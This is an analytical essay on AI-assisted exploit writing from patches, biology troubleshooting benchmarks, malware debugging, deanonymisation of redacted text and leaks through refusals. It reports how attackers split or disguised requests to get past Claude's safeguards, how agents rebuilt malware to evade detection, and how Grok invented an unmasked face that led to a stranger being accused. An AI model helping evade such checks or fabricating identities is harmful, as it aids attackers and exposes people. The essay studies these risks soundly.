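Anthropic got higher rates with Claude Mythos Preview, a predecessor of the model behind Fable 5. *Measuring LLMs' impact on N-day exploits* (Xiao, Abbott and colleagues, 2026) presented the results on 8 June, the day before Fable 5's launch. From 18 patches for the Firefox browser, the model produced 14 crashes and eight working exploits, the first in just under an hour. From 21 patches for the Windows kernel, it produced 18 crashes and eight exploits that gave an ordinary user full control of the machine, at about $2,000 each. Opus 4.8, which was publicly available, produced two exploits for Firefox and none for Windows.

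The developer was testing its own product, under easier conditions than in the university test. The model had readable code for Firefox and Microsoft's advisories for Windows, and it got three tries at each step. The Firefox trials targeted only the part of the browser that executes web pages' code.

*PoCEvolve* (2026) reports a far lower cost for producing proofs of concept, which demonstrate a flaw but may fall well short of a usable attack. It reports success on 79.5% of a set of JavaScript vulnerabilities at about $0.25 each, and a simpler version of the system reached 85.3%.

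The same caution applies to a widely repeated story from May. The Decoder's *AI turns patches into working exploits in 30 minutes* reports that the security analyst Himanshu Anand used a language model to exploit newly patched flaws in React, a popular toolkit for building websites. The exploit could make a site unavailable but not break into it, and Anand tried it only on a local test application. A more serious React flaw in December 2025 let attackers run their own code on a server. A real public exploit for that flaw began circulating about 30 hours after disclosure, according to *React2Shell (CVE-2025-55182)* by Lachlan Davidson (2025), who discovered the flaw.

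Anthropic's rules for Fable 5.1 distinguish between locating a flaw and exploiting it. That distinction has some support, because most people who know where a flaw is are still far from being able to exploit it. The support will weaken as models without such safeguards improve, and models newer than any in these tests are already in use.

Defenders also have less time in real attacks. The security firm Mandiant estimated the average time between a flaw's disclosure and its exploitation at 63 days in 2018–2019 and 44 days in 2020–2021, according to figures collected by Low Orbit Security. More recent reports put the average exploitation before the patch exists. Attackers who strike that early cannot have learned of the flaw from the patch, so patch comparison explains only part of this trend.

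### Do published fixes still favour defenders?

Withholding a fix protects users only if nobody else finds the flaw, and other people now find the same flaws quickly. When Anand reported a serious flaw in an online shop in April, ten others had reported it within the previous six weeks. Publishing the fix at least lets users close the flaw.

Louis Nyffenegger (2026), founder of the training company PentesterLab, thinks defenders still have the advantage. AI helps them understand reports, write patches and release them faster, while an attacker must still understand the flaw, build an exploit and find targets that have not updated. But Nyffenegger adds that attackers have become much more capable, and that trying to reconstruct a flaw from its fix now costs almost nothing.

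Figures from VulnCheck, a security firm that tracks vulnerabilities, fit both halves of this view. Clubic's *Twice as many security flaws recorded in 2026 as in 2025* (2026) reports that the year's count had passed 100,000 by mid-November, and that VulnCheck attributes most of the increase to AI. The share of flaws that attackers exploit stayed near 1.4%. If exploits had become so easy to write that most flaws were worth attacking, that share should have risen. But because the number of flaws doubled, the number exploited also about doubled, to roughly 1,400, and that figure excludes undetected attacks.

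A patch also can't favour anyone until someone writes it. VulnCheck examined Anthropic's public ledger of flaws found by AI. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (2026), 217 were marked as fixed and Anthropic had reported another 4,866 to the software's maintainers, so about 4% were fixed. The other 96% have no patch for an attacker to study, but someone with a similar model could find them independently.

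On this evidence, publishing fixes still favours people who install them promptly, but it does much less for those who can't. Xiao and colleagues single out industrial control systems and medical devices, which often have fixed maintenance windows or cannot stop running, and so stay exposed long after an exploit exists.

A patch can also draw attention to the code around it. In December 2025, React (2025) announced that researchers had found two more vulnerabilities while trying to get past the previous week's fix. Users who had already updated had to update again.

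### Shorter secrecy and less conspicuous fixes

Under *coordinated disclosure*, someone who finds a flaw tells the software's maker privately and waits, often for 90 days, before going public. This embargo gives the maker time to prepare a fix. It works only if nobody else finds the flaw or notices the fix in the meantime.

The Linux fix in Kaufman's test was shared during an embargo that failed. Hyunwoo Kim, who found the flaw, told a closed list of Linux security engineers about its importance and shared the fix publicly without explaining it. Another researcher independently reported the same flaw nine hours after Kim did. Then someone else noticed the public fix, realised its security implications and published them, which ended the embargo. Kaufman favours very short embargoes that get shorter over time, because long ones make a flaw seem less urgent than it is and limit who can help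 fix it.

In oss-security's *Coordinated Disclosure in the LLM Age* (2026), a mailing-list discussion among open-source developers, Jeremy Stanley is "sorely tempted" to assume that others can easily find any flaw that a researcher found with a language model, which would make an embargo pointless.

The main difficulty with a shorter deadline is the backlog. If maintainers can't write fixes as fast as reports arrive, a shorter deadline means more flaws become public before anyone has fixed them, and attackers can learn about those flaws without a patch. A few days of secrecy can also be valuable. The React team published its fix for the December 2025 flaw four days after Davidson reported it, and CyberScoop reports that hosting companies used the time to put protections in place for their customers.

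Other proposals try to make the fix less informative. Programmers have long hidden security fixes among unrelated changes, and Brumley and colleagues considered the same idea in 2008. Nyffenegger doubts that it still works, because fatigue doesn't limit how much a language model can read. The evidence mostly supports this doubt. Akamai's system couldn't pick out the fix among 3,791 changed functions in 2025. But in the *CyberBinGym* test, the two best models found more than 80 of the 100 flaws, even though half of the fixes changed at least 1,003 lines of source code.

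Nyffenegger suggests disguising the reason for a change instead, for example by releasing a security fix as a routine clean-up. Judging by the Lübeck results, this could hide some fixes, because the models tested there relied heavily on the written description. It would also hide them from defenders, who use the same descriptions to decide which updates are urgent.

Brumley and colleagues also proposed encrypting patches. The maker would send everyone the encrypted patch in advance and later broadcast a short key, so that all users could install the patch at the same time. Computers that were offline would miss the key, and everyone else would wait longer for a fix that already existed. The scheme also works poorly for open-source software, because those projects normally publish the corrected code.

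Faster releases avoid these problems. Mozilla, which makes Firefox, recently began releasing its small updates roughly weekly instead of monthly. For the patches in Anthropic's test, the median time between the public fix and the release was 19 days.

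## What does correcting a dangerous procedure or program add?

Correcting a dangerous procedure or program is dangerous because the new version works, whereas a patch can be dangerous because it exposes a flaw in the old version.

A baker follows a recipe that gives an oven temperature of 130 °C, and the loaf comes out pale and doughy. The baker sends the recipe to a model and asks what to change, and the model answers "230". The answer is useful only to somebody who has the recipe and knows which number to replace.

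The number helps more the longer the baker would have taken to find it. Say the recipe has ten quantities, each with 15 other plausible values, and a loaf takes three hours. Any baker who is told the answer needs to bake only one loaf. A baker who knows only that one quantity is wrong has 150 changes to try, which takes about 226 hours on average. A more experienced baker who sees the pale crust and suspects the oven has 15 changes to try, which takes about 24 hours on average.

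It also depends on whether the baker gets everything else right. Let *p* be the chance of getting the faulty step right without help, and *q* the chance that all the other steps go well. If the steps succeed or fail independently, a correct answer raises the chance of a good loaf by

*q*(1 − *p*).

The people who gain most from the answer can do nearly everything and are stuck on one step. A beginner with an even chance at each of five steps has a *q* of 1/16, so the answer adds about 3 percentage points. A baker who has the same trouble with the oven but gets each of the other four steps right 95% of the time gains about 41 points. An expert who would have fixed the oven anyway gains almost nothing.

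### Why evaluators test troubleshooting

Anyone can read a published laboratory method, but learning why an attempt at one failed is harder because much of that knowledge is *tacit*. People pick it up through practice, often beside someone more experienced, and rarely write it down. AI Frontiers' *AIs Are Disseminating Expert-Level Virology Skills* argues that the need for such skills has meant that few people could misuse dangerous biology, and that public AI models could remove this barrier.

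Evaluators treat skill at troubleshooting as a sign of risk. A model that only recites a method gives a user little more than a library would, but one that can work out from a description why an experiment failed may provide help the library can't. Troubleshooting is also convenient to test, because it is common in ordinary research and the questions don't have to include anything overtly dangerous.

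### The Virology Capabilities Test

The best-known test of this kind is the Virology Capabilities Test (VCT), which the biosecurity organisation SecureBio and the Center for AI Safety, a research non-profit, released in 2025. According to AI Frontiers, they developed its 322 multiple-choice questions with 57 expert virologists. SecureBio says the questions cover fundamental, tacit and visual knowledge and focus on experiments that have gone wrong. They concern methods with dual-use potential and leave out general molecular biology and overtly hazardous material. A model has to select every correct statement, so one with only partial knowledge scores poorly.

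Experts did badly on the test, and models now do much better. *LLMs outperform experts on challenging biology benchmarks* (Justen, 2025) found that in spring 2025 OpenAI's o3 already scored twice as high as expert virologists on the questions without images. The table gives later scores on the full test, including Anthropic's results from September 2026 and the score in SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report*.

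| Who took the test | Score | Tester |
|---|---|---|
| Human experts, average | 22.1% | Figure that Anthropic uses as its baseline |
| GPT-5.5, pre-release version | 52.0% | SecureBio |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | about 54% | SecureBio |
| Claude Opus 5 | 55% | Anthropic |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 58% | Anthropic |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 59% | Anthropic |

GPT-5.5 beat every expert who took the test, which only Gemini 3.1 Pro had done before. The experts often answered only some of the questions, but a 30-point lead is too large to explain that way. The gaps between the models mean much less, because the order of Opus 5 and Mythos 5 reverses on an older version of Anthropic's test setup, where Opus 5 scored 59% and Mythos 5 56%.

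Scores from different versions of the test are not comparable either. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) used 350 virology troubleshooting questions from SecureBio on which the average human score was 40%, not 22%. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) counted 279 questions in the full VCT but left out the 172 that need images. The remaining 107 make up less than half of the test and exclude the part that depends on looking at an experiment.

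SecureBio has a companion test on human pathogens that experts consider especially open to misuse. GPT-5.5 scored 64.7% and refused 0.1% of the questions. OpenAI had switched off its external filters for the assessment, so in normal use those filters would have to do nearly all the blocking. Claude Opus 4, an older model, refused more than 90% of the questions on the same test.

### Correcting a faulty protocol

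ProtocolQA, a test made by the research organisation FutureHouse, is closer to the bread recipe. FutureHouse took published laboratory protocols and altered or removed single steps. Each question describes the result of following the faulty version, and the correct answer is a change that would fix it.

The *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026) used 82 of these questions in multiple-choice form and found that its coding model did no better than similarly capable open models. OpenAI rewrote 108 of them as short-answer questions, which are harder and closer to what a real user would ask. It also gave the test to 19 scientists with PhDs and more than a year of laboratory experience. OpenAI describes the planted errors as "egregious", so a good score shows that a model can catch gross mistakes but is weaker evidence that it can catch subtle ones.

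Anthropic's system card for Mythos 5.1 includes a similar test in molecular biology. According to *Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1*, a commentary on the card, the troubleshooting score rose from 67%, the previous best for a Claude model, to 70%, while the score for understanding protocols fell from 80% to 77%. These changes are small, and they don't show how the model compares with a scientist. On SecureBio's molecular biology test, which covers routine methods that any laboratory in the field needs, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 60%, higher than any of the experts.

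All of these tests use ordinary or borderline material. Evaluators infer that a model good at correcting harmless protocols could correct dangerous ones too. That inference is plausible because much of the skill is the same, but nobody can responsibly publish the test that would confirm it.

### Chemistry

The public evidence on chemistry from developers and official evaluators is thin. Anthropic assesses chemical and biological weapons together, but every automated test in its risk assessment of Mythos 5.1 is biological. For chemistry, it relied on experts who tried to plan harmful scenarios with the model's help and rated that help from 0 to 4. Two chemists rated it as comparable to a knowledgeable expert. A third gave it 0, which on Anthropic's scale means nothing useful beyond textbooks and a simple web search. So few ratings, so widely split, are weak evidence of how much the model helps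 with chemistry.

Anthropic's earlier card for Mythos Preview has a similar imbalance, with one section on chemical risk and several on biology, including a trial of how much the model helped people with virology protocols. The Mythos 5.1 card also has a general organic chemistry test, on which the commentary reports a rise from 66% to 69%. The test measures knowledge of the subject and doesn't isolate the ability to work out why a procedure failed.

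### A trial with 153 novices

Written tests don't measure hands-on laboratory skill. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports an eight-week trial in a real laboratory with 153 people who had little or no laboratory experience. Of these, 77 were randomly assigned to use language models as well as the internet, and 76 to use the internet alone. Participants were given goals and a stocked laboratory, but had to work out the methods themselves. The models came from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, and their safety classifiers were switched off.

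The main measure was whether a participant completed a core sequence of three tasks. Four of the 77 people with models did so (5.2%), and five of the 76 without (6.6%). Chance could easily produce a difference this small.

The low success rates also made it harder for the trial to detect a difference between the groups. Hong and colleagues had planned for about 19% of the internet group and 40% of the model group to finish. They calculate that, at the rates they saw, the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success, which would have raised the internet group's 6.6% to about 12%.

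Other results point to some benefit. In the task of keeping cells alive and growing, 68.8% of the model group succeeded, against 55.3% of the internet group, and the model group did so about six days sooner. The researchers also divided the tasks into 22 steps, and for 21 of them, a larger share of the model group completed the step. A later analysis that pooled the tasks estimated that models made success at a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. That range includes no effect and a small reduction in success, and the researchers chose this analysis after seeing that few people had finished.

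The bread formula gives one way to explain how progress can increase at nearly every step with no gain in completion. When the chance of getting everything else right is small, help with any single step hardly changes the chance of finishing.

The models also gave bad advice that beginners couldn't recognise as bad. In the task of choosing genetic materials, the model group submitted its first requests sooner than the internet group but was no more likely to ask for the right ones. Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource, ahead of any single model. Hong and colleagues suggest that some laboratory skills are easier to learn by watching than by reading.

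### What the trial can show about newer models and skilled users

Hong and colleagues tested help in general rather than correction. None of the participants received a nearly working procedure with one mistake in it, so the trial can't show how much fixing such a mistake would have helped.

The trial weakens the case for reading VCT scores as a direct measure of danger. Participants could use o3, which had already doubled the experts' score on the text questions, yet access to the models brought no visible rise in completed work. A newer model with a higher score may not bring one either. The trial can't rule out a rise, though. None of its models is newer than August 2025, and Hong and colleagues warn against using the results to estimate the worst that frontier models could do. Better models might give fewer wrong answers about materials, and people may have become better at questioning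 them.

Anthropic treats Mythos 5.1 as though it could significantly help people with basic technical training make known chemical or biological weapons, while acknowledging that it is hard to be sure.

The trial provides even less evidence about skilled users. An expert knows what to ask, can describe a failure precisely, and will often notice when the answer is wrong. Anthropic's expert testers found errors of scale in Mythos 5.1's plans, and some of its figures turned out to be guesses. People who knew how to challenge the model tended to catch these errors, while others carried them forward. Biology experts rated the model's help at a median of 2 out of 4, which means it saves an expert meaningful time and fills gaps in neighbouring fields. SecureBio's staff likewise found that GPT-5.6 Sol gave experts meaningful help with dual-use tasks, though they still had to guide it because its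 judgement was limited.

A defensive planning exercise in the same system card tested people between novice and specialist. Five biologists with PhDs, each working with an expert in language models, planned how to protect a crop from an engineered disease. Two teams included specialists in plant disease and three did not. The specialist teams scored slightly higher overall, but the graders could not reliably tell the two kinds of plan apart, and the best generalist team beat one of the specialist teams on every measure. The exercise had only five teams and no laboratory work, but the result fits the idea that models help most where a capable person lacks one particular piece of knowledge.

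### How Fable 5 handles biology requests

Anthropic's biology classifiers for Fable 5 cover whole fields, such as virology, that Anthropic treats as dual use. They don't single out corrections, so a request to fix a failed procedure in one of these fields should go to the weaker model like any other request. Blocking by field suits corrections in one respect, because the request will usually show the subject of the work even when the answer is only a number, so the classifier doesn't need to determine whether that number is dangerous.

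The block hinders people who troubleshoot for a living. A vaccine researcher whose experiment has failed, for example, cannot use the strongest public model to find out why. Anthropic accepted this because its assessments showed that Fable 5 could give malicious users capabilities they could not find elsewhere, and because the alternative was to delay the whole model by weeks or months. For the August update that narrowed the block, staff rewrote the classifier's rules to describe harmless uses in detail, consulted experts inside and outside the company, and retrained the classifier. Professional researchers still need separate approval to use less restricted models, and Anthropic kept strong biology safeguards on Fable 5.2 in November.

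With the safeguards OpenAI had in place at its limited release, GPT-5.6 Sol answered 99% of the safe biology prompts in SecureBio's test but refused only 66% of those it should have refused. The best models refuse more than 90%.

Since August, Opus 5 has been the weaker model that users fall back to when Fable 5 blocks a biology request. On the VCT, Opus 5 scored within four points of Mythos 5, which is the same underlying model as Fable 5, and it scored higher than Mythos 5 on the older setup. Both legitimate and malicious users who fall back to Opus 5 may therefore lose little help with this sort of troubleshooting. However, Opus 5 has its own safeguards, and Anthropic's case for the switch is based on biological ability in general, of which the VCT measures one part.

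Anthropic's report *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes how such blocks worked in practice. One researcher spent weeks using Claude to plan dual-use experiments. The classifiers on stronger models block that kind of work, so the researcher used only Anthropic's weakest models, and the company judged the help to be mainly clerical. In two other cases, researchers redesigned toxins with little interference from the classifier. Anthropic says it intended this, because the classifier is meant to keep novices away from known weapons, and the research could have led to medicines as well as poisons. It concluded that classifiers alone can't separate good from bad uses in such technical fields.

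### Debugging malware

The same problem arises when the failing program is malware, meaning software built to do harm. Anthropic bans using Fable 5 to debug malware but allows using it to take malware apart and learn how it works, which defenders do routinely. A defender and the malware's author could both send the same file and ask why it crashes, and explaining the crash would tell the author what to fix.

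Mishcon de Reya's *Anthropic's first year of AI Threat Intelligence rewrites the attacker risk model* (2026) reports that 67.3% of the 832 accounts Anthropic banned for malicious cyber activity, or about 560, had used AI for attack tools such as malware. The figure doesn't distinguish between writing a tool and repairing one.

Some of the cases in Anthropic's September report are clearly repairs. One group, which Anthropic links to Russian state espionage, used AI agents to monitor whether security products had begun to detect its malware. When one did, the agents altered and rebuilt the malware until the products no longer recognised it. The error being fixed was a successful detection, so each fix undid some of the defenders' work. Anthropic warns that attackers who automate this cycle could, at least in theory, outpace the people writing new detections.

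In another case, a lone French-speaking activist used Claude to write and debug an exploit in a single session, and the exploit then worked against at least four websites. A third group, in China, had agents repeatedly edit exploit code and test it on the group's own copies of the target product until it worked.

These attackers could test a correction within seconds by running the program again, whereas the novices in the laboratory had to wait days for cells to grow. A malware author therefore loses little time when the model is wrong, and the model can try again. In the laboratory, a wrong answer may waste a week, which limits the harm a fallible model can do but also makes a correct answer more valuable.

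Anthropic chose these cases as the most notable it had found, so they are weak evidence of how often such repairs succeed. Anthropic also can't observe what the same people would have managed without Claude. None of the cyber cases involved Fable or Mythos models.

In the report's clearest example of a correction request, a group in northern Yemen used Claude to write guidance software for rockets, hiding the purpose and spreading the work over many sessions. Anthropic's safeguards blocked many but not all of the requests. The group then test-fired a guided rocket, apparently without success, and within hours asked Claude why it had failed. Anthropic banned the accounts and has no evidence that the group fielded a working weapon.

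## What can be recovered from redacted or anonymised text?

Redaction mostly hides the connection between a name and a document, so a restored name is usually harmless on its own. Suppose a village newsletter prints a complaint about the choir, signed "a member, name withheld", and a reader pastes the letter into a chat and asks who wrote it. If the model answers "Ruth", that name is harmless by itself but identifies the writer to someone who also has the letter.

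When a model names the writer of an anonymised text, the reliability of the answer depends on how the model got the name. If an editor covered the signature with a strip of paper, anyone who lifts the strip has *recovered* the name with certainty. If the writer mentions singing alto for forty years and only Ruth has sung that long, a reader can *infer* the name, which is then as reliable as the clue. A model with no useful clue may still offer a plausible *guess*. The answer looks the same in all three cases, so the name alone doesn't show how the model arrived at it.

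### Text left in the file

Failed redactions are older than language models. In *Story Beyond the Eye*, Bland, Iyer and Levchenko (2022) tested 11 popular PDF redaction tools. Two drew a black box over the text but left the text in the file. The researchers also searched millions of public documents and found more than 6,000 redactions with this fault, thousands of them in US court records.

The US Justice Department made the same mistake in December 2025, when it released files on the sex offender Jeffrey Epstein. The Washington Examiner's *DOJ erroneously discloses information meant to be redacted from Epstein files* reports that the newspaper easily uncovered some of the hidden text. The Standard's *Government says its fixing redactions in Epstein related files* reports that Associated Press reporters found some names blacked out in one copy of a document but visible in another. Anyone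 who compared the copies could restore the names, much as comparing two versions of a program locates a repaired flaw.

Todd Blanche, a senior department official, replied that the department fixed such errors whenever victims or their lawyers reported them, and that the errors affected about 0.001% of the material. Even that small a share can do serious harm, because the people exposed included victims of sexual abuse.

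A language model adds little to failures like these, where the text is still there to read, but it matters more when the text has been removed and only clues to it remain.

### Clues on the page

A removed word leaves a gap that shows the word's width. In Times New Roman, *martian*, *templar* and *mineral* have exactly the same width, so a gap of that size fits all three but rules out *cat*. Bland and colleagues found that PDFs made with Microsoft Word also contained finer information about the missing letters. A typical PDF revealed about 13 bits about a missing surname, enough to pick out one person among roughly 8,000 (2¹³), such as the staff of a large company.

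Such a document could leak up to 15.9 of the 19.6 bits needed to identify a full name from a voter register. The researchers calculated that an attacker who always chose the best-fitting name could then be right 38% of the time. They notified Adobe, Microsoft and the Justice Department, among others, and released software that repairs some of the faults.

### Clues in what people write

Removing a person's name from a text leaves everything else they said, and *Beyond Memorization* (2023) measured how much language models could infer from it. According to the survey *Privacy Issues in Large Language Models* (2023), researchers labelled 520 Reddit profiles by hand with eight personal details, including age, income and birthplace. GPT-4's first answer was right 84.6% of the time. People could make the same inferences, but the models made them about 240 times faster and at a hundredth of the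 cost.

Getting from a list of details to a name was much harder in 2023. Nyffenegger, Stürmer and Niklaus (2023), in *Anonymity at Risk?*, worked with Switzerland's Federal Supreme Court, which could check the models' answers because it knows who the people in its anonymised rulings are. Across 7,673 rulings, the models identified one person. The team then took seven rulings in which it had already identified the person by hand from press coverage, and gave GPT-4 access to a collection of news articles. GPT-4 identified five of the seven, although it produced the full name only once. It had to combine several articles with the ruling, because no single article was enough to identify the person.

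Models that search the web can now gather such material themselves. Lermen, Swanson and colleagues (2026), in *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs*, tested one on 338 users of the technology forum Hacker News who had linked their accounts to their LinkedIn profiles. The researchers summarised each user's posts, removed names and other direct identifiers, and asked the model who the person was. It named 226 correctly (67%) and 25 incorrectly, at a cost of $1 to $4 per user. People who make their identity public probably leave more clues than people who are hiding it, so the success rate is likely lower for people who are hiding.

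In the same study, the researchers judged that the model had correctly identified nine of 33 scientists from redacted interviews published by Anthropic, though they couldn't fully confirm this. In a larger test, they matched 987 LinkedIn profiles against about 89,000 Hacker News accounts. When tuned so that 99% of its answers were right, the system found 45.1% of the matching accounts, compared with 0.1% for an older method that used no language model.

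For *AgentDoxx*, Wen and Li (2026) wrote 822 artificial interviews, each based on public facts about a real person, so that they could check whether systems identified the right person. The five best systems identified 47% to 48% of the people. Without web search, three models with downloadable weights identified 15% to 28% from what they had learned in training.

Wen and Li also tested defences on 143 of the interviews that at least one system had solved. Standard software for masking names lowered the average success rate only from 75.1% to 62.0%, because the identifying information was often in ordinary phrases, such as a job description next to a project and its dates. Replacing true details with plausible false ones lowered it to 34.2%, but several systems attributed the contradictions to transcription errors and still named the right person.

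Most recently, Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues (2026, *Frontier models need only one text*) gave Claude Fable 5.2 anonymous reviews that researchers had written for a machine-learning conference in 2020. From a single review, without biographical facts or search, the model named the reviewer in 55% of 15,136 cases. Neither the reviews nor their authorship had ever been public, so the model couldn't have memorised the answers.

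Success depended heavily on how much of a person's other writing the model had probably seen. The model rated how familiar each person was from their name alone. It identified 76% of the reviews by people it rated as very familiar and none by people it rated as unknown. Having another model reword the text cut Claude Opus 5.5's success from 41% to about 16% for one set of private reviews, but only from 35% to 31% for research papers.

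### When the restored name is wrong

A method that works well in a test can mostly accuse the wrong people in use. Lermen and colleagues give a formula that explains why. Let *π* be the share of targets who really are among the candidates. Let *t* be the chance that the system names such a target correctly, *m* the chance that it names somebody else instead, and *f* the chance that it names anybody when the target isn't there at all. The share of its answers that are right is then

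*πt* / (*πt* + *πm* + (1 − *π*)*f*).

With invented values of *t* = 0.5, *m* = 0.02 and *f* = 0.01, 96% of the answers are right if every target is among the candidates. If only one target in 100 is among them, 33% of the answers are right and the rest point to uninvolved people.

A system can protect against this by answering less often. Lermen and colleagues estimate that a version of theirs could keep 90% of its answers right even if only one target in 10,000 had a match, but it would then find only about 9% of the people who could be found. Fable 5.2's confidence ratings are also informative. On recent public texts, it named the right author 27% of the time overall, but 87% of the time when it rated its confidence at 25% or more. The rating helps a user who reads it, but not someone who later sees only the name.

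In January 2026, after a masked immigration agent shot and killed a woman named Renee Good in Minneapolis, pictures supposedly showing the agent without a mask spread online. Lead Stories (2026), a fact-checking site, found no footage from the scene that showed the agent's uncovered face. One person who posted a picture said they had asked Grok, the AI tool on the social network X, to remove the mask. The photograph did not show what the mask covered, so Grok's restoration could only be an invention.

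Other posts gave the agent a name, which was also wrong; a federal court filing named a different man. The name in the posts belonged to the owner of a gun shop in Missouri, who resembled the invented face and told PolitiFact he had never been to Minnesota. New Hampshire Public Radio (2026) reports that the shop owner woke to find his Facebook page under attack. The rumour also affected the publisher of the *Minnesota Star Tribune*, who has the same name.

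Bostrom's definition of an information hazard excludes this case because the information was false, but it still harmed people who had no connection to the picture. One caption credited Grok, but this did not prevent the harm. Another post presented the face as the agent's and asked whether anyone had seen him.

### Do current models decline?

Models mostly don't refuse to identify people in anonymised text. In the Swiss study, GPT-4 consistently declined to guess when the researchers gave it 50 rulings without the news articles, but later models have been more willing. *From Weak Cues to Real Identities* (2026) reports that Claude 4.5 almost never refused an explicit request to link anonymous records to a person. GPT-5 refused up to 25% of the time on one kind of task and about 5% on others. No model refused when the researchers presented the same work as ordinary data analysis. Lermen and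 colleagues doubt that AI companies can block deanonymisation, since its steps resemble routine summarising, searching and ranking.

Desai and colleagues found that refusals also depend on how a user reaches the model. They sent Fable 5.2 the same 500 Reddit comments with the same question by two routes. It refused 16 through the interface that programmers use to connect their own software, and 199 through Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool. The researchers had replaced Claude Code's standard instructions with their own, so the standard instructions don't explain the gap.

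The model cited the harm of naming the wrong person in 185 of the 199 refusals, and privacy in only 42. The concern about wrong names fits the overall accuracy, but it is weakest where the model is confident, because those answers are usually right and the person at risk is then the true author.

Instructing a model to protect privacy makes it identify fewer people but doesn't reliably stop it. When Wen and Li added such an instruction, the average success rate for identifying people fell from 75.1% to 21.6%. Two of the 12 systems no longer identified anyone, but Gemini 3.7 Flash still identified half of the people. Among the answers that withheld the name, 58% still described the person, often with an occupation, an employer and a field of research. A reader could find the name by searching for those details, so a filter that looks only for names would miss much of the leak.

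### Testing, journalism and history

Some people need to know whether a redaction can be undone. The Swiss researchers compare their work to the break-in tests that companies run on their own computers, and urge courts to run similar checks before publishing rulings. They see a public benefit beyond privacy. German courts published barely 1% of their rulings in 2021, which the researchers suggest is partly due to fear of liability for poor anonymisation.

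Trying to restore the removed text is also becoming a standard way to test redaction software. *Domain Agnostic Text Redaction from Natural Language Rules using Instruction Tuning* (Arunagiri, Khan and colleagues, 2026) scores its system partly by the estimated chance that the removed text can be reconstructed. *RedacBench* (Jeon, Kim and Shin, 2026) lists 8,053 statements that a reader could infer from 514 documents, then checks which can still be inferred after redaction. More advanced models could remove more of the sensitive statements, but preserving the harmless ones remained difficult.

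A court that tests the redaction in its own ruling already knows the name, so it learns from a correct answer only that the redaction is weak. It could also submit the name with the ruling and ask whether the two can be connected. But someone with a list of possible names could ask the same question about each one.

Journalists don't have the original and may want the hidden text itself, some of which is of public interest. One exposed line in the Epstein files, quoted by The Washington Times (2025), concerned alleged payments to witnesses, not the identity of a victim. Associated Press reporters compared copies of documents, as someone trying to identify victims would have done, but they reported the redaction failure and not the names. Historians have the easiest case, because a conjectured word in a damaged letter from 1750 exposes no living person and an editor can mark it as a conjecture.

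### What a classifier would need to know

A classifier that reads only the answer gets just a name or a phrase. If it also read the request, it could often detect redaction from a black bar or the words "name withheld". But a transcript that an interviewer has anonymised by rewording contains no such mark, and an unsigned review looks like any other writing. The question "Who wrote this?" is harmless when the text is a famous poem, but answering it could endanger a whistleblower when the text is an anonymous complaint.

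The classifier would also need information about who or what removed the text, and why. A court may have hidden a witness's identity, an official may have hidden something embarrassing, or damp may have damaged the page. The request may omit the reason, and the user may not know it or may lie about it. Court staff could perhaps prove who they are, but an amateur historian often has no institution to vouch for them.

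It is even harder to establish whether the restored text is true, because the classifier would usually need the record that the redaction protects. Knowing whether it is true wouldn't be enough to prevent harm, since a correct name exposes the person whom the redaction protected and a wrong one can expose a stranger. Letting the model answer only when it is confident would protect most of the strangers but let through the names most likely to be right. To protect both groups, a classifier would have to judge whether anyone has good reason to stay unnamed, which can't be determined from the model's accuracy or confidence.

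## Can saying that an error exists, or refusing to say, reveal something?

A one-word reply can reveal information, and so can a refusal if the asker can work out when the other party would have refused. Governments had this problem with secrets, and computer scientists had it with databases, long before AI developers did.

### What ten answers can carry

One player thinks of a whole number from 1 to 1,024, and the other asks yes-or-no questions. Asking "Is it above 512?" leaves 512 numbers whether the answer is yes or no. The next question leaves 256, and the tenth leaves one. In general, *n* answers can separate 2*ⁿ* possibilities, and 2¹⁰ = 1,024.

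A club treasurer with 1,024 rows of sums, one of them wrong, could play the same game with a model. Asking whether the mistake is in the first 512 rows halves the search, and ten yes-or-no replies are enough to find the row, though none of them names it. If the model gets one reply wrong, the treasurer can still find the row by asking every question twice, and a third time if the replies disagree, which takes at most 21 questions.

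A yes-or-no reply carries a full bit only when both answers were equally likely. "Is it 700?" will almost always get a no, which rules out one number and carries about 0.001 bits, while a yes would identify the number and carry all ten bits.

How much "there is a mistake here" reveals also depends on how likely a mistake was. A writer who hears it about a first draft learns almost nothing, because nearly every first draft has one. Someone who hears it about a program that experts have checked for 20 years learns more. If only one such program in 1,000 had a serious flaw, the remark would carry log₂ 1,000, or about 10 bits. That is as much as the comparison of the two calendar programs gave, although the remark doesn't locate the flaw.

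### The Smyth Report and *The Progressive*

In August 1945, days after the atomic bombings of Japan, the US Army released an official account of the bomb project by the physicist Henry DeWolf Smyth. The Smyth Report described the project's work to the public and set out what its scientists could now discuss. The new edition that Princeton University Press published the next month left out one sentence about a technical problem.

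Soviet specialists noticed that the second edition omitted a sentence from the first. Someone with only the first edition had no reason to linger on that sentence, but anyone who compared the two could see that American officials regretted publishing it. If the book had 4,096 sentences, the deletion provided the 12 bits of information needed to pick out that one.

It is hard to know how much this helped the Soviet project, which also had spies inside the American one. But the first edition was already in circulation, so the deletion could have hidden the sentence only from people who had never seen that edition. Leaving the sentence in would probably have drawn less attention to it.

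In March 1979 the US government sued to stop *The Progressive*, a small political magazine, from printing an article on how the hydrogen bomb works. Howard Morland, a journalist, had pieced it together from unclassified sources and interviews. Without the lawsuit, most readers could not have told whether he was right. To win, the government had to persuade a judge that the article contained real secrets, and by arguing this it told everyone that Morland was at least close.

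The judge granted a temporary ban. The government dropped the case in September, after a newspaper printed similar information in a letter from another amateur researcher. The magazine published the article in November.

The confirmation applied to the article as a whole and didn't show which details were correct, and Morland printed a correction the following month. The government also faced a dilemma, because silence would have let the article appear at once. Suing delayed it for about six months but made it famous.

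### "Neither confirm nor deny"

An official who denies every false rumour and declines to comment on the true ones soon reveals which rumours are true. The usual remedy is to give the same reply in both cases.

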